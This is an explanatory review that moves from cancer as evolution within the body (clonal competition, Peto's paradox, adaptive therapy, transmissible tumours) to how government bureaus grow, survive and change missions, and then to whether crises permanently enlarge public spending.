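Some mutations that help a clone spread do little to make it dangerous. Among donors aged 65 to 85, about 10% of cheek cells had a *NOTCH1* driver mutation, while 16% of head and neck cancers had a mutation in that gene. For *TP53*, the figures were 3% and 69%. If every cell were equally likely to become cancerous, and cancers gained no further mutations, the two figures for each gene would match. They are close for *NOTCH1*, which suggests that its mutations enlarge clones without adding much risk, but far apart for *TP53*.

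*NOTCH1* mutations may even protect against cancer. In the oesophagus they are about three times as common in healthy cells as in cancers. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that in mice, too, cells that have lost this gene spread through the lining with age but are worse at forming tumours. *Cell competition* describes mice in which cells with a related defect replaced the entire lining of the oesophagus. The tissue then became crowded and the mutants returned to balanced growth. More than a year later the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours. A mutation can therefore take over a whole tissue and then stop spreading, because its advantage depended on having weaker neighbours to displace.

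Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, found that mutant clones also remove early tumours. They gave mice drinking water containing a chemical from tobacco smoke, which produced mutant clones and microscopic tumours in the oesophagus. Ten days after the treatment ended, each mouse had hundreds of these tumours, some with only about 20 cells. A year later, mice had about one tumour each.

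The tumour cells had not died or stopped dividing, and mice without a working immune system lost their tumours just as quickly. Tumours disappeared faster when the researchers introduced highly competitive mutant clones into the surrounding tissue, and fewer disappeared when a drug removed the clones' advantage over the tumours. These results are strong evidence that the clones were pushing the tumours out. It is unknown whether the same happens in people, but it would help explain why the human oesophagus contains so many driver mutations and so few cancers.

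### The body's layers of defence

Competition between clones protects the body by accident, but animals have also evolved defences against cancer. Animals that died of cancer before breeding left no offspring, so natural selection among animals favoured mechanisms that restrain selection among their cells. These mechanisms work at several levels.

The first is inside the cell. The protein p53, made by the gene *TP53*, responds to problems such as damaged DNA. It can stop the cell from dividing, start repairs, or make the cell kill itself if the damage is too severe. People normally inherit two working copies of the gene. Those with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit only one and are extremely prone to cancer.

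The structure of a tissue is another defence. The lining of the intestine consists of millions of small pits, each maintained by a few stem cells at the bottom. Other cells move up out of the pit and soon fall away, taking their mutations with them. A mutant stem cell may take over its own pit but cannot easily spread to the next. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that this slows evolution within the body, because selection then acts on pits, which are far fewer than cells. Healthy cells can also expel a mutant neighbour. According to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis*, cells in the mouse pancreas and intestine push out living cells that carry mutations in *Ras*, a common cancer gene.

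The immune system looks for the abnormal cells that remain. If each of three defences stopped 99% of dangerous cells, and they failed independently, only one cell in a million would get past all of them. Real defences are less independent. Losing *TP53* can disable the responses to damage and to unauthorized division at once, and the cell's descendants inherit that loss, so they need to get past only the remaining defences.

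### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If every cell carried the same risk, large and long-lived animals would get far more cancer than small ones. Suppose that a cancer needs k mutations in the same cell, each occurring at a low, steady rate u. After a time t, the chance that a particular cell has all of them is about (ut)ᵏ, so the risk for a body of N cells is roughly

N(ut)ᵏ.

A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. If a cell needed four mutations to become cancerous, the human risk would be 1,000 × 30⁴, or about 800 million times the mouse's. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that the real difference is far smaller, a puzzle now called Peto's paradox. The usual explanation is that larger animals have evolved better defences against cancer.

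Elephants are the usual example because they have many extra copies of *TP53*. Published counts range from about 20 to 40, probably because some include only the copies inherited from one parent. Aktipis reports that adding an elephant copy to human and dog bone cancer cells in the laboratory restored their tendency to kill themselves when damaged. This shows that the gene can work as a defence, but not how much cancer the extra copies prevent in elephants.

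Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, rejected the paradox after comparing post-mortem records for 263 species. Larger species had more cancer among amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals alike. The Asian elephant had less cancer than its size predicts, but not exceptionally little.

In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that Peto never claimed that size makes no difference. The paradox is that the difference is so small, a point Simons (2025) also makes in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. The slope that Butler and colleagues estimated for birds and mammals supports these critics. It implies that a species 1,000 times heavier has about 2.4 times as much cancer, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.6. A simple count of cells would predict 1,000 times as much, even without allowing for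 a longer life.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "paradox" should mean. Both sides accept that large animals have evolved stronger defences and that cancer rates rise somewhat with body size. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), an analysis of 16,049 post-mortems, also found this rise, but only after adjusting for length of pregnancy, since species with longer pregnancies had less cancer.

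They disagree more about how to detect the defences. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly had less cancer than others of the same size, and inferred that defences had evolved along with large bodies. Compton and colleagues object that this measure treats rapid shrinking the same as rapid growth. Elephant records are also too inconsistent to show how well protected elephants are. Two studies agree that about 41% had some kind of tumour, but one found cancer in 0.4% and the other in 14.6%.

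### Adaptive therapy

Treatment can also change which cells become most common. A high dose of a cancer drug kills most of the cells that are sensitive to it, but a few resistant cells may survive and then multiply without competition. Similarly, when Californian citrus growers sprayed DDT, it killed the beetles that had kept scale insects scarce, and the scale insects multiplied. Adaptive therapy is meant to keep resistant cells from taking over by leaving many sensitive cells alive. It is based on the assumption that resistance puts cells at a disadvantage, for example because they use energy to pump out the drug, so sensitive cells outcompete resistant ones while the patient is off the drug.

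Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, tried this in 17 men with prostate cancer that had spread despite hormone treatment. Abiraterone slows such cancers by blocking testosterone production. The doctors tracked each tumour through PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. They stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen to half its original level, restarted it when PSA returned to its original level, and repeated the cycle.

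They compared these men with 16 others at the same hospital who took the drug continuously. The cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress with adaptive therapy and 14.3 months with continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time off the drug, and in four of them the cancer still had not progressed after more than four years.

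The researchers explain these results with a model like the one for invading plants, but with a rival population in place of enemies. If S is the number of sensitive cells and R the number of resistant ones, the resistant population grows at the rate

rR[1 − (R + αS)/K],

where r and K mean the same as they did for the plants, and α is the number of resistant cells that one sensitive cell displaces. The resistant population shrinks whenever R + αS is greater than K. Zhang and colleagues set K at 10,000 and estimated that α was about 6. At that value, about 1,700 sensitive cells are enough to make a small resistant population shrink. If α were 2, it would take 5,000.

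Their simulations suggest that most of the men eventually relapsed because doctors continued the drug for too long. The doctors waited for scans before stopping treatment, and by then some men's PSA had fallen below 10% of its original level. In this explanation, few sensitive cells were left to compete with the resistant ones. That fits the model, but the researchers had estimated α from the same patients, nobody observed the competition directly, and PSA does not distinguish sensitive cells from resistant ones.

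The comparison between the two groups is also weak. The trial was small, and the men in the comparison group had chosen continuous treatment instead of being assigned to it at random. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticized an early report on 11 of the patients because it did not report blood markers that predict survival. He concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomized trial showed otherwise.

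In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) accepted that their controls were imperfect. They showed that the groups had similar tumour grades, PSA levels and sites of spread, but the hospital had not routinely measured one of the relevant blood markers in the comparison group. Unmeasured differences between the groups could therefore explain some of the benefit.

*Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reviews earlier randomized trials of on-and-off hormone treatment, which found little or no difference from continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues reply that one of these trials began with eight months of continuous treatment, which would have killed nearly all the sensitive cells. Their explanation is plausible but rests on simulations made after the trial. ANZUP, a cancer trials group, describes a randomized trial called ANZadapt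 that compares adaptive with continuous treatment. This trial should give a better test.

### Tumours that outlive their hosts

Selection within a tumour is unusually intense. When a cell divides, it copies nearly all of the instructions that govern its behaviour, and a tumour the size of a grape can contain hundreds of millions of cells competing for the same space and oxygen. Few other things that gain power without a plan copy themselves so faithfully and in such large numbers.

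Most cancers also lose everything they have gained when their host dies. The next patient's tumour starts from a healthy cell and has to acquire its own mutations. Tumours in different patients resemble each other because similar mutations succeed in similar bodies. Selection within a body also can't favour tumours that spare their host, since faster-growing clones displace slower ones long before the host dies.

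A few cancers escape this limit because their cells can infect new hosts. Tasmanian devils, meat-eating marsupials, spread a facial tumour by biting each other. Pearse and Swift (2006) found the same rearranged chromosomes in tumours from different animals. One devil had been born with an unusual chromosome that its tumour lacked, so the tumour could not have grown from that devil's own cells. Since people first noticed the disease in 1996, it has killed most of the devils in many areas.

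Shellfish can catch cancer too. Aktipis and colleagues describe a leukaemia-like disease that has affected up to 95% of soft-shell clams in some populations. Metzger and colleagues (2015) found that the cancer cells in clams from distant parts of the North American coast were genetically almost identical to each other but did not match their hosts.

The most successful known example is a tumour that dogs pass on during mating. Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2019) sequenced genes from 546 of these tumours from around the world and concluded that all of them descend from one dog that lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. The tumour seldom kills, and many dogs eventually clear it. This mildness may have helped it spread, since a living dog can infect others, but it may also just reflect the dogs' immune response. The researchers found little sign that new mutations were still giving the cells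 an advantage, so the cancer seems to have spread mostly with abilities it acquired early on.

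## Agency records and case studies: how government bureaus grow, survive and change their missions

Unlike tumour cells, government officials can plan. An official may have clear aims for a career, a team or a programme even if nobody has decided how large the whole government should become. Bureaus also leave public records of their staff and budgets, so researchers can check whether a bureau grew and sometimes who asked for it to grow.

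### Parkinson's law and the Admiralty

The best-known account of unplanned growth in government is *Parkinson's Law* (1955), a humorous essay by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson. He argued that the number of officials rises at much the same rate whether their work grows, shrinks or disappears. His two reasons were that officials want subordinates but not rivals, and that they make work for each other.

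Parkinson imagined an official, A, who feels overworked. Sharing the job with an equal would create a rival for promotion, so A asks for two juniors, because a single junior would be almost an equal. When the juniors feel overworked in turn, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what one did. They pass drafts to each other for correction, and A stays late correcting the result until it is the letter he would have written alone.

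Under this rule, an official who feels overworked asks for two subordinates. Growth compounds because each new official can follow the same rule and adds to everyone else's work. Seven officials form 21 pairs who might send each other papers, and fifteen form 105, so paperwork can grow faster than staff.

Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. By his figures, the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 in 1914 to 20 in 1928, and the number of officers and men fell by almost a third. Over the same period, the number of Admiralty officials rose 78%, from 2,000 to 3,569.

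However, the last figure appears to date from four years earlier. Hansard (1924), the official report of debates, records a member of Parliament quoting a staff of 3,569 in March 1924, and the minister's reply did not dispute it. Ministers later gave lower totals (Hansard, *Staff and Personnel*, 1926; Hansard, *Personnel and Admiralty Staff*).

| Date | Admiralty headquarters staff | Officers and men in the navy |
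|---|---|---|
| Summer 1914 | 2,072 | 146,047 |
| March 1924 | 3,569 | 99,477 |
| April 1926 | 3,271 | 100,486 |
| Autumn 1927 | 3,195 | 102,709 |

The staff therefore shrank by about a tenth between 1924 and 1927, while the navy grew slightly. The decline seems to have continued, since Hansard (1931) gives a civil staff of 2,828 in January 1929 and 2,762 two years later. Parkinson also calculated annual growth of 5.6% by dividing 78% by 14 years. The compound rate is 4.2%, below the range of 5.17 to 6.56% that his mock-scientific formula supposedly always produces.

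The Admiralty still had about 50% more staff in 1927 than in 1914. Ministers attributed the increase to new laws, new weapons and the expansion of a naval planning staff that had barely existed before the war. According to Hansard (1930), the Admiralty had also been seriously understaffed in 1914 and had since taken over work from contractors. These explanations came from the department that had grown, and some of them account for few posts. Pensions staff rose only from 25 to 42 (Hansard, 1927), and naval personnel at headquarters rose from 152 to 261 (Hansard, 1925). Together, these additions make up about a ninth of the total increase.

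A parliamentary committee called comparisons between Admiralty staff and naval personnel misleading, as Hansard (1928) records, but it also reported that the Admiralty could cut its staff substantially without making the navy less efficient, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928). The department probably had some surplus staff. Parkinson's figures can't show how many, because he counted ships and sailors but didn't measure the department's work.

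His second example, the Colonial Office, has the same weakness. Its staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, although the empire had begun to shrink by then. But in 1940 Parliament had given the office a larger role in funding colonial development, so the empire's size is a poor measure of the office's work.

### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

In Parkinson's account, an official gets new assistants just by asking, but somebody has to pay them. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen proposed how a bureau could get the money, and he developed the idea in a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest possible budget, because pay, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it.

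The key assumption is that the head offers the legislature a whole package of services for a single total budget, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. The head knows how much the legislature values the services, but, as the political scientists Miller and Moe explain, the bureau has an effective monopoly over information about their true cost.

In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of service is worth about 200 to the legislature, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The total value of Q units is therefore 200Q − Q²/2, and they cost 75Q + Q²/4 to produce.

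| Units of service | Value to the legislature | Cost | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 160 | 19,200 | 18,400 | 800 |
| 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |

Niskanen treats 100 units as the efficient output, because a competitive industry would produce that much. But a legislature that can only accept or refuse would take 160 units for 18,400, since a gain of 800 is better than nothing. The bureau can keep enlarging its offer until value equals cost:

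200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + Q²/4.

Dividing by Q and rearranging gives Q = 125/0.75, or about 166.7 units. The budget is then 19,444, nearly twice the efficient budget of 10,000, and the legislature loses its entire gain.

The bureau in this example produces too much, but at the lowest cost per unit it can manage. Niskanen showed that waste appears when demand is much stronger. The bureau then reaches the point where more service would be worth nothing while its budget still exceeds its costs, so it has no reason to find or reveal the lowest cost.

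The oversized budget depends on the all-or-nothing offer. A legislature could order 100 units if it knew the costs, and it would get better offers if it could turn to a rival bureau. Niskanen recommended that governments let bureaus compete.

The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, objects that officials have little reason to want a large budget as such. In his example, an official who must spend $9.9 million of a $10 million budget on paper for tax forms has far less money to use freely than one who has $1 million and no duties. Friedman concludes that officials would try to maximize the surplus, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of the promised services. The official with the smaller budget also has more power by this report's definition. In a 1996 reassessment, Niskanen called the general approach of his book clearly incomplete.

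### Do officials gain when their bureaus grow?

If officials seek larger budgets to raise their own pay, pay should rise when an agency grows. In *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap tested this on a sample of 15,000 white-collar employees from 45 US federal agencies. They compared changes in pay and staff numbers between 1980 and 1985, allowing for differences between the employees.

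Only one of many tests found a statistically significant link between agency growth and salaries, and it was tiny. Doubling an agency's size would have raised its salaries by 4.4% relative to those in an agency that did not grow. The link disappeared when the Department of Defense was left out. Growth probably had little effect on salaries because federal employees were on a national pay scale and earned promotion largely through seniority, whether or not their agency was growing.

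This is good evidence against pay as a motive for ordinary federal employees in those years. It is weaker evidence about agency heads, who have the most influence over budgets and may care more about reputation or power.

Votes and opinions offer another test. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a 1991 collection edited by the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion, includes studies of officials' voting, attitudes, unions and budgets. In their own study with Donald Blake, they treated votes for the Democratic Party as support for larger government. American public employees did lean towards the Democrats, but Johnson and Libecap describe the link as modest at best. They also cite a Michigan survey in which state employees, like other voters, wanted the state to spend less. Blais and Dion concluded that officials usually do ask for more money, but that there is weaker evidence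 that they profit from it or can get as much as Niskanen's model implies.

### Officials who prefer a smaller bureau

Some officials may do better by making their bureau smaller. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), by the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, began an alternative theory that he later called bureau-shaping. In his account, senior officials have the most influence over a budget but gain little from increasing it. They would rather work in a small unit close to ministers, with interesting policy questions and no routine management, so they try to move routine work to other organizations.

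Dunleavy also separated the money a bureau spends on itself from the money it passes on. Suppose a pensions agency pays out £10 billion a year and spends £100 million on its own staff and offices. Raising pensions by a tenth adds £1 billion to its budget, but its officials may gain only more work and closer scrutiny. Dunleavy therefore expected officials to seek growth mainly in bureaus that spend most of their budget on their own operations.

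In *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (1995), Brian Dollery and Peter Hamburger tested both models on the Australian federal government. They counted 142 bureaus in 1982–83 and 163 in 1991–92. During that time 46 bureaus disappeared and 67 appeared, but total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030. Only 15 of the new bureaus clearly fitted Dunleavy's pattern of separating policy work from routine services, and a bureau's type of budget did not predict whether it grew.

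The bureaus that survived the whole period gave Niskanen's theory some support. After the researchers excluded the ten largest and the ten smallest, the average staff of the remaining 72 rose 17%, from 317 to 371. Someone who studied only these survivors might conclude that bureaus naturally grow, even though the government as a whole employed fewer people. The researchers thought the preferences of the governing Labor Party explained the changes better than either theory. For example, employment in social services rose by about 35%, while employment in defence, intelligence and foreign affairs fell by 19%.

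The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often prefer autonomy to size. They want a task that no rival agency shares and few outsiders will interfere with, so they may refuse new work that would bring rivals or scandal. J. Edgar Hoover, who led the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement partly because he feared the work would corrupt his agents. The FBI did not receive general authority over drug crimes until 1982.

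Wilson's earlier essay, *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, describes an agency's size as one way that power can accumulate in a bureaucracy. An agency can also gain discretion that it can use without regard to the public good. A bureau could therefore gain power while its staff and budget stayed level, and measuring either would not reveal the change.

### How long agencies last

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, was the first systematic study of agency survival. Kaufman found that 148 (85%) of 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, which suggested that agencies seldom disappear.

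David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) reached the opposite conclusion from Kaufman, finding that 62% of US agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly, gives 251 of 426, or 59%. If agencies appeared evenly over the period and faced a constant risk of ending, the 59% figure implies that about 4% ended each year. Kaufman's figure implies about 0.3%.

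Much of this gap could come from how the researchers chose their agencies. Kaufman compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so his survival rate left out agencies that began and ended between those years. The agencies on his 1923 list had also already survived long enough to appear on it, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation.

A hypothetical government shows how large this effect can be. It creates ten agencies every year, of which five last exactly ten years and five last forever. After a hundred years it has 500 permanent agencies and 50 temporary ones. A researcher who checks those 550 agencies fifty years later will correctly find that 50, or 9%, have ended. Another, who follows the 500 agencies created during those fifty years, will also correctly find that 200, or 40%, have ended.

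An agency can end while much of its work continues under another name. For example, the United States Information Agency lost its separate identity in 1999 when the State Department absorbed its functions, according to *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019).

Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency termination. Agencies were at higher risk when their opponents came to power. Selection here favours agencies with political protection, which are not necessarily the ones that grow fastest. A large budget may win an agency supporters, but it may also attract opponents.

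### Closures and cuts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the second Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had delivered most American foreign aid since 1961. It cancelled more than 80% of the agency's programmes and moved most of the remaining work to the State Department by July. It also cut the Department of Education's staff by about half, but abolishing the department would require an act of Congress.

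In July 2025, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit that distributed federal money to radio and television stations. The corporation's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. The head of the federal personnel office estimated in late 2025 that about 317,000 employees would leave the federal government that year and about 68,000 would join.

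A new government may also close a body whose purpose it supports. In March 2025, eight months after taking office, Britain's Labour government announced that it would abolish NHS England, which oversees England's health service, and move its work into the health ministry. The government supported the health service but wanted to remove duplicated management.

Because these cases are prominent, they cannot be used to estimate how often agencies typically close. But they show that a higher authority can quickly reverse decades of growth, even in an old agency with thousands of staff, whereas no comparable authority controls the mutant clones in a tissue.

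### New goals for old organizations

An organization can also outlast its original purpose by adopting a new one. The standard example is the charity now called the March of Dimes. President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided after an illness diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. The entertainer Eddie Cantor urged people to send dimes to the White House and called the campaign the March of Dimes. The foundation spent the money on research and patient care, and built about 3,000 local chapters.

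The foundation funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine and organized a 1954 trial of about 1.8 million children. In April 1955, the researchers announced that the vaccine worked. The United States had about 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 but fewer than 1,000 in 1962. The foundation had largely achieved its goal and so lost its main reason for asking for donations.

After the polio vaccine was introduced, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later renamed the March of Dimes, still had its chapters, experienced fundraisers and a public used to giving. In 1958, its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would also work on birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases. It soon dropped arthritis and concentrated on birth defects, and in 2003 it began a major campaign against premature birth.

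The sociologist David Sills had studied the foundation's volunteers for a 1957 book, *The Volunteers*, and called this kind of change a succession of goals. Many of the volunteers he interviewed valued the organization itself and believed that it could take on other problems. Its leaders planned the change, but Roosevelt and O'Connor had not built the network in 1938 to fight birth defects. The resources they gathered to fight polio turned out to be useful for other goals, which made it easier for the foundation to continue than to disband.

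Success stories like this one can make organizations seem better at surviving than they are. Sills contrasted the foundation with groups that failed to adapt, such as the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s. After the government introduced Social Security and the economy recovered, the movement lost more than 95% of its members.

Mission creep is more gradual, because an organization adds tasks without completing the first. The phrase became common in 1993 during the United Nations operation in Somalia, which expanded in three steps:

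1. In December 1992, the Security Council authorized a force under American leadership to protect deliveries of food during a famine.
2. In March 1993, it gave the force's successor the further tasks of disarming militias and helping to rebuild the country's institutions.
3. In June 1993, after gunmen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, it called for the arrest of those responsible. American troops began to hunt the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid.

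On 3 October, a raid to capture Aidid's associates turned into a battle in which 18 American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis died. Within days, President Bill Clinton set a date for American troops to leave.

The Security Council authorized each new task in response to a problem that was already visible, and the original mandate did not include the manhunt. But some of the expansion was intended from the start, since the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had pressed for disarmament in 1992. The added tasks did not bring more power. The first force had about 37,000 troops at its peak, while the Council authorized only 28,000 personnel for its successor.

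### How much of the growth anyone intended

The clearest case of unplanned growth in these records is a small rise in US federal pay grades. Supervisors often placed jobs in a higher grade than the work justified, partly to make up for pay that had fallen behind the private sector. The average grade rose from 8.16 in 1980 to 8.69 in 1989, and Johnson and Libecap estimated that by 1985 the practice had raised a typical employee's pay 3% above what Congress had authorized. A supervisor needed no motive beyond wanting to reward or keep one employee. Congress received repeated reports of the practice but made no serious effort to stop it.

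Someone usually backs larger increases. The first reason the Admiralty gave for its growth in 1924 was new legislation. In Australia, the bureaus that expanded were mostly those a Labor government would be expected to favour. Legislators may also want a bureau to grow because it spends money in their districts. Niskanen expected a bureau's suppliers of labour and materials to support its growth for a similar reason.

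Parliament could have intended each of the Admiralty's new duties without ever deciding that the headquarters should grow by half. Such growth happens when the parts of an organization seek local gains and none of them seeks the total. Unlike a tumour or an ant colony, a government has leaders who can read the staff figures, ask for reasons and set a limit. Once they have seen and approved the total, its continued growth is at least partly their choice.

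## Long-run spending statistics: whether crises enlarge government for good

A government's leaders can limit its growth, but in a war or a depression they often lift the limits, and citizens accept taxes they would normally resist. If leaders later restore only some of the limits, each crisis leaves the state larger than before. Economists have looked for this pattern in up to two centuries of data on public spending, usually measured as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

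### The displacement effect

British government spending grew from 9% of national output in 1890 to 37% in 1955. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, pointed out that it had grown in jumps. Spending peaked in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952, during wars or preparations for war. After each world war it fell, but only to a plateau well above the old one.

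To explain why government spending stays high after wars, Peacock and Wiseman assumed that governments like to spend more, that citizens dislike paying more tax, and that governments cannot entirely ignore their citizens. In quiet times, people's idea of a tolerable tax rate hardly changes, so spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. During a war, people accept much higher taxes, and by the end they are used to paying them. The government can then afford programmes it already wanted. Peacock and Wiseman called this shift the displacement effect. They added that wars draw attention to social problems. In Britain, for example, wartime bombing forced the state to take over work from charitable hospitals, which helped lead to the National Health Service.

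The higher plateaus might only have reflected the lasting costs of war. Peacock and Wiseman therefore subtracted debt interest, war pensions and peacetime defence, and found that the jumps remained. But in *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, a chapter of the same book, they concede that spending was already growing quickly just before 1914. At that rate, it would have reached about the same share of output by 1955 without any jumps. If spending's share of output rises by half a percentage point a year, it will be five points higher after a ten-year crisis, even if the crisis contributed nothing. To show that a crisis permanently enlarged a government, a researcher has to compare its later size with the size it would have reached without the crisis, which nobody can observe.

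### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs developed a broader version of this idea in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. In his account, government grows at its usual pace until a crisis, expands quickly, and stays large while the crisis lasts. It then shrinks only part of the way back and resumes its usual growth from a level above its old path. The hypothetical bureau that added ten staff in every crisis and shed eight afterwards is an example of this ratchet effect.

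Higgs, in *Government Growth*, distinguishes a government's size from its scope (the number of matters it tries to control) and its power to coerce. The three can grow at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately widened the scope and power of the US government, but took about two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, adds that some emergency agencies and laws outlast a crisis (New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War) and that courts may treat emergency rulings as precedents. A legislature could therefore cut spending to its old level and still leave the government with more power than before.

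The economist Gordon Tullock objected that the ratchet doesn't fit the American record. In *Government Spending*, he points out that US spending returned slowly to its old level after each war until the 1920s, and grew smoothly after 1953, without the steps a ratchet should produce. Higgs can answer the first point, because he thinks belief in limited government used to be a strong check and later weakened. But this answer makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher would have to measure the strength of that belief separately.

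### Tests across countries

Several economists have tested whether ordinary recessions produce a ratchet. Government spending rises as a share of output in any recession, because output falls. If a government spends 40 out of a national output of 100, and output drops to 95, its share rises to 42.1% without any new spending. That increase disappears when output recovers, so a ratchet requires the share to rise more in bad years than it falls in good ones.

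Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied 22 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, between 1975 and 1998. For each percentage point by which a country's growth fell below its average, government spending as a share of the economy rose by about 1.8% of its own level over that year and the next. For each point above average, it fell by only about 0.7%. One year a point below average and one year a point above would therefore raise a share of 30% to about 30.3%.

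In the researchers' model, these gains level off because spending's share of GDP grows more slowly as it gets larger. They estimated that the ratchet eventually adds about 2% of GDP to spending. The average share rose by 8.5 percentage points between 1974 and 1998, so the ratchet could explain about a quarter of the increase.

The evidence is much weaker for individual countries. The estimated effect was positive in 16 of the 22 but statistically significant in only three: the United States, Canada and Japan. Even in the United States, spending fell from 21.0% to 19.8% of GDP over the period, so a ratchet can operate while other forces shrink the total. The data cover only central governments, and the test measures effects only within two years, so it would have missed the effect of a law like the Social Security Act.

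Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, used much longer records, from 1800 to 2006 for Sweden and from 1830 to 2006 for Britain. They found no significant ratchet in Sweden in any period. In Britain they found an asymmetry between the world wars and a larger one after 1945, which they estimate added almost 10 percentage points to the spending share between 1948 and 1984. But the later asymmetry arose because spending grew quickly in good times, whereas the ratchet theory predicts that governments raise spending in bad times and then fail to cut it. This result instead supports the explanation that governments expand when they can afford to. Durevall and Henrekson concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth.

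The response to a crisis may also depend on who is in office. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied 69 countries from 1975 to 2015. After economic crises, government size and regulation increased more under left-wing governments than under others. They also found some evidence that crisis policies tend to become permanent whichever party governs next. This claim is more cautious than the one in their 2016 draft, *And Yet It Grows*, which reported "clear evidence" of this in every policy area.

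According to a summary of the draft *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), right-wing governments tended not to reverse the increases when they returned to power. If so, one party may expand the state and its opponents may leave the expansion in place, each for its own reasons. Government may then end up at a size that neither party would have chosen.

### Sweden

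Sweden is the strongest counterexample to the theory that crises build large governments. It stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s. The table shows government spending as a percentage of GDP, using figures that Higgs reprints from the economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht.

| Year | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
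| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 1996 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

The First World War fits the theory well in these figures. Britain's share doubled between 1913 and 1920, while neutral Sweden's hardly changed. Yet by 1960 Sweden had almost caught up with Britain, and by 1980 its share was much larger.

The economist Bryan Caplan abandoned the crisis theory because of Sweden, then changed his mind again when he looked at the spending data. In *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, he reports that Sweden's spending share jumped by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 points in the United States. Sweden also faced a crisis, because it had to prepare for an invasion that never came.

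This reply weakens the counterexample but doesn't remove it. A wartime jump is evidence for a ratchet only if some of it lasts, and nearly three fifths of the Swedish government's growth between 1913 and 1980 came after 1960, in peacetime. Later crises did not raise spending permanently either. Durevall and Henrekson found that Swedish spending peaked in 1982 and 1993, both during economic crises, and fell afterwards. By 2006 it was 54.3% of GDP, compared with 60% in 1980. Sweden shows that a state can become very large mainly through peacetime growth, although crises may still have enlarged other states.

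### Income, age and votes

The oldest rival explanation is that governments grow because people become richer. The German economist Adolph Wagner argued in the late nineteenth century that a more complex economy needs more regulation, and that richer people want more services such as education. Wagner's law is the claim that, as a result, government spending grows faster than the economy. Durevall and Henrekson tested it with the equation

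ln(G/Y) = a + b ln(y),

where G/Y is the spending share, y is real income per person, and a and b are constants. The law requires b to be greater than zero. For Sweden between 1920 and 2006, b was 0.73, which means that a 10% rise in income went with a rise in the spending share from, say, 30% to 32.2%.

Before the 1860s, government's share of the economy fell as incomes rose in both countries. It rose with incomes from then until the First World War, and again from 1920 until the early 1970s. After that, it changed little as incomes rose. Wagner's law therefore describes the period in which these countries built modern schools, health services and pensions, but not the periods before and after.

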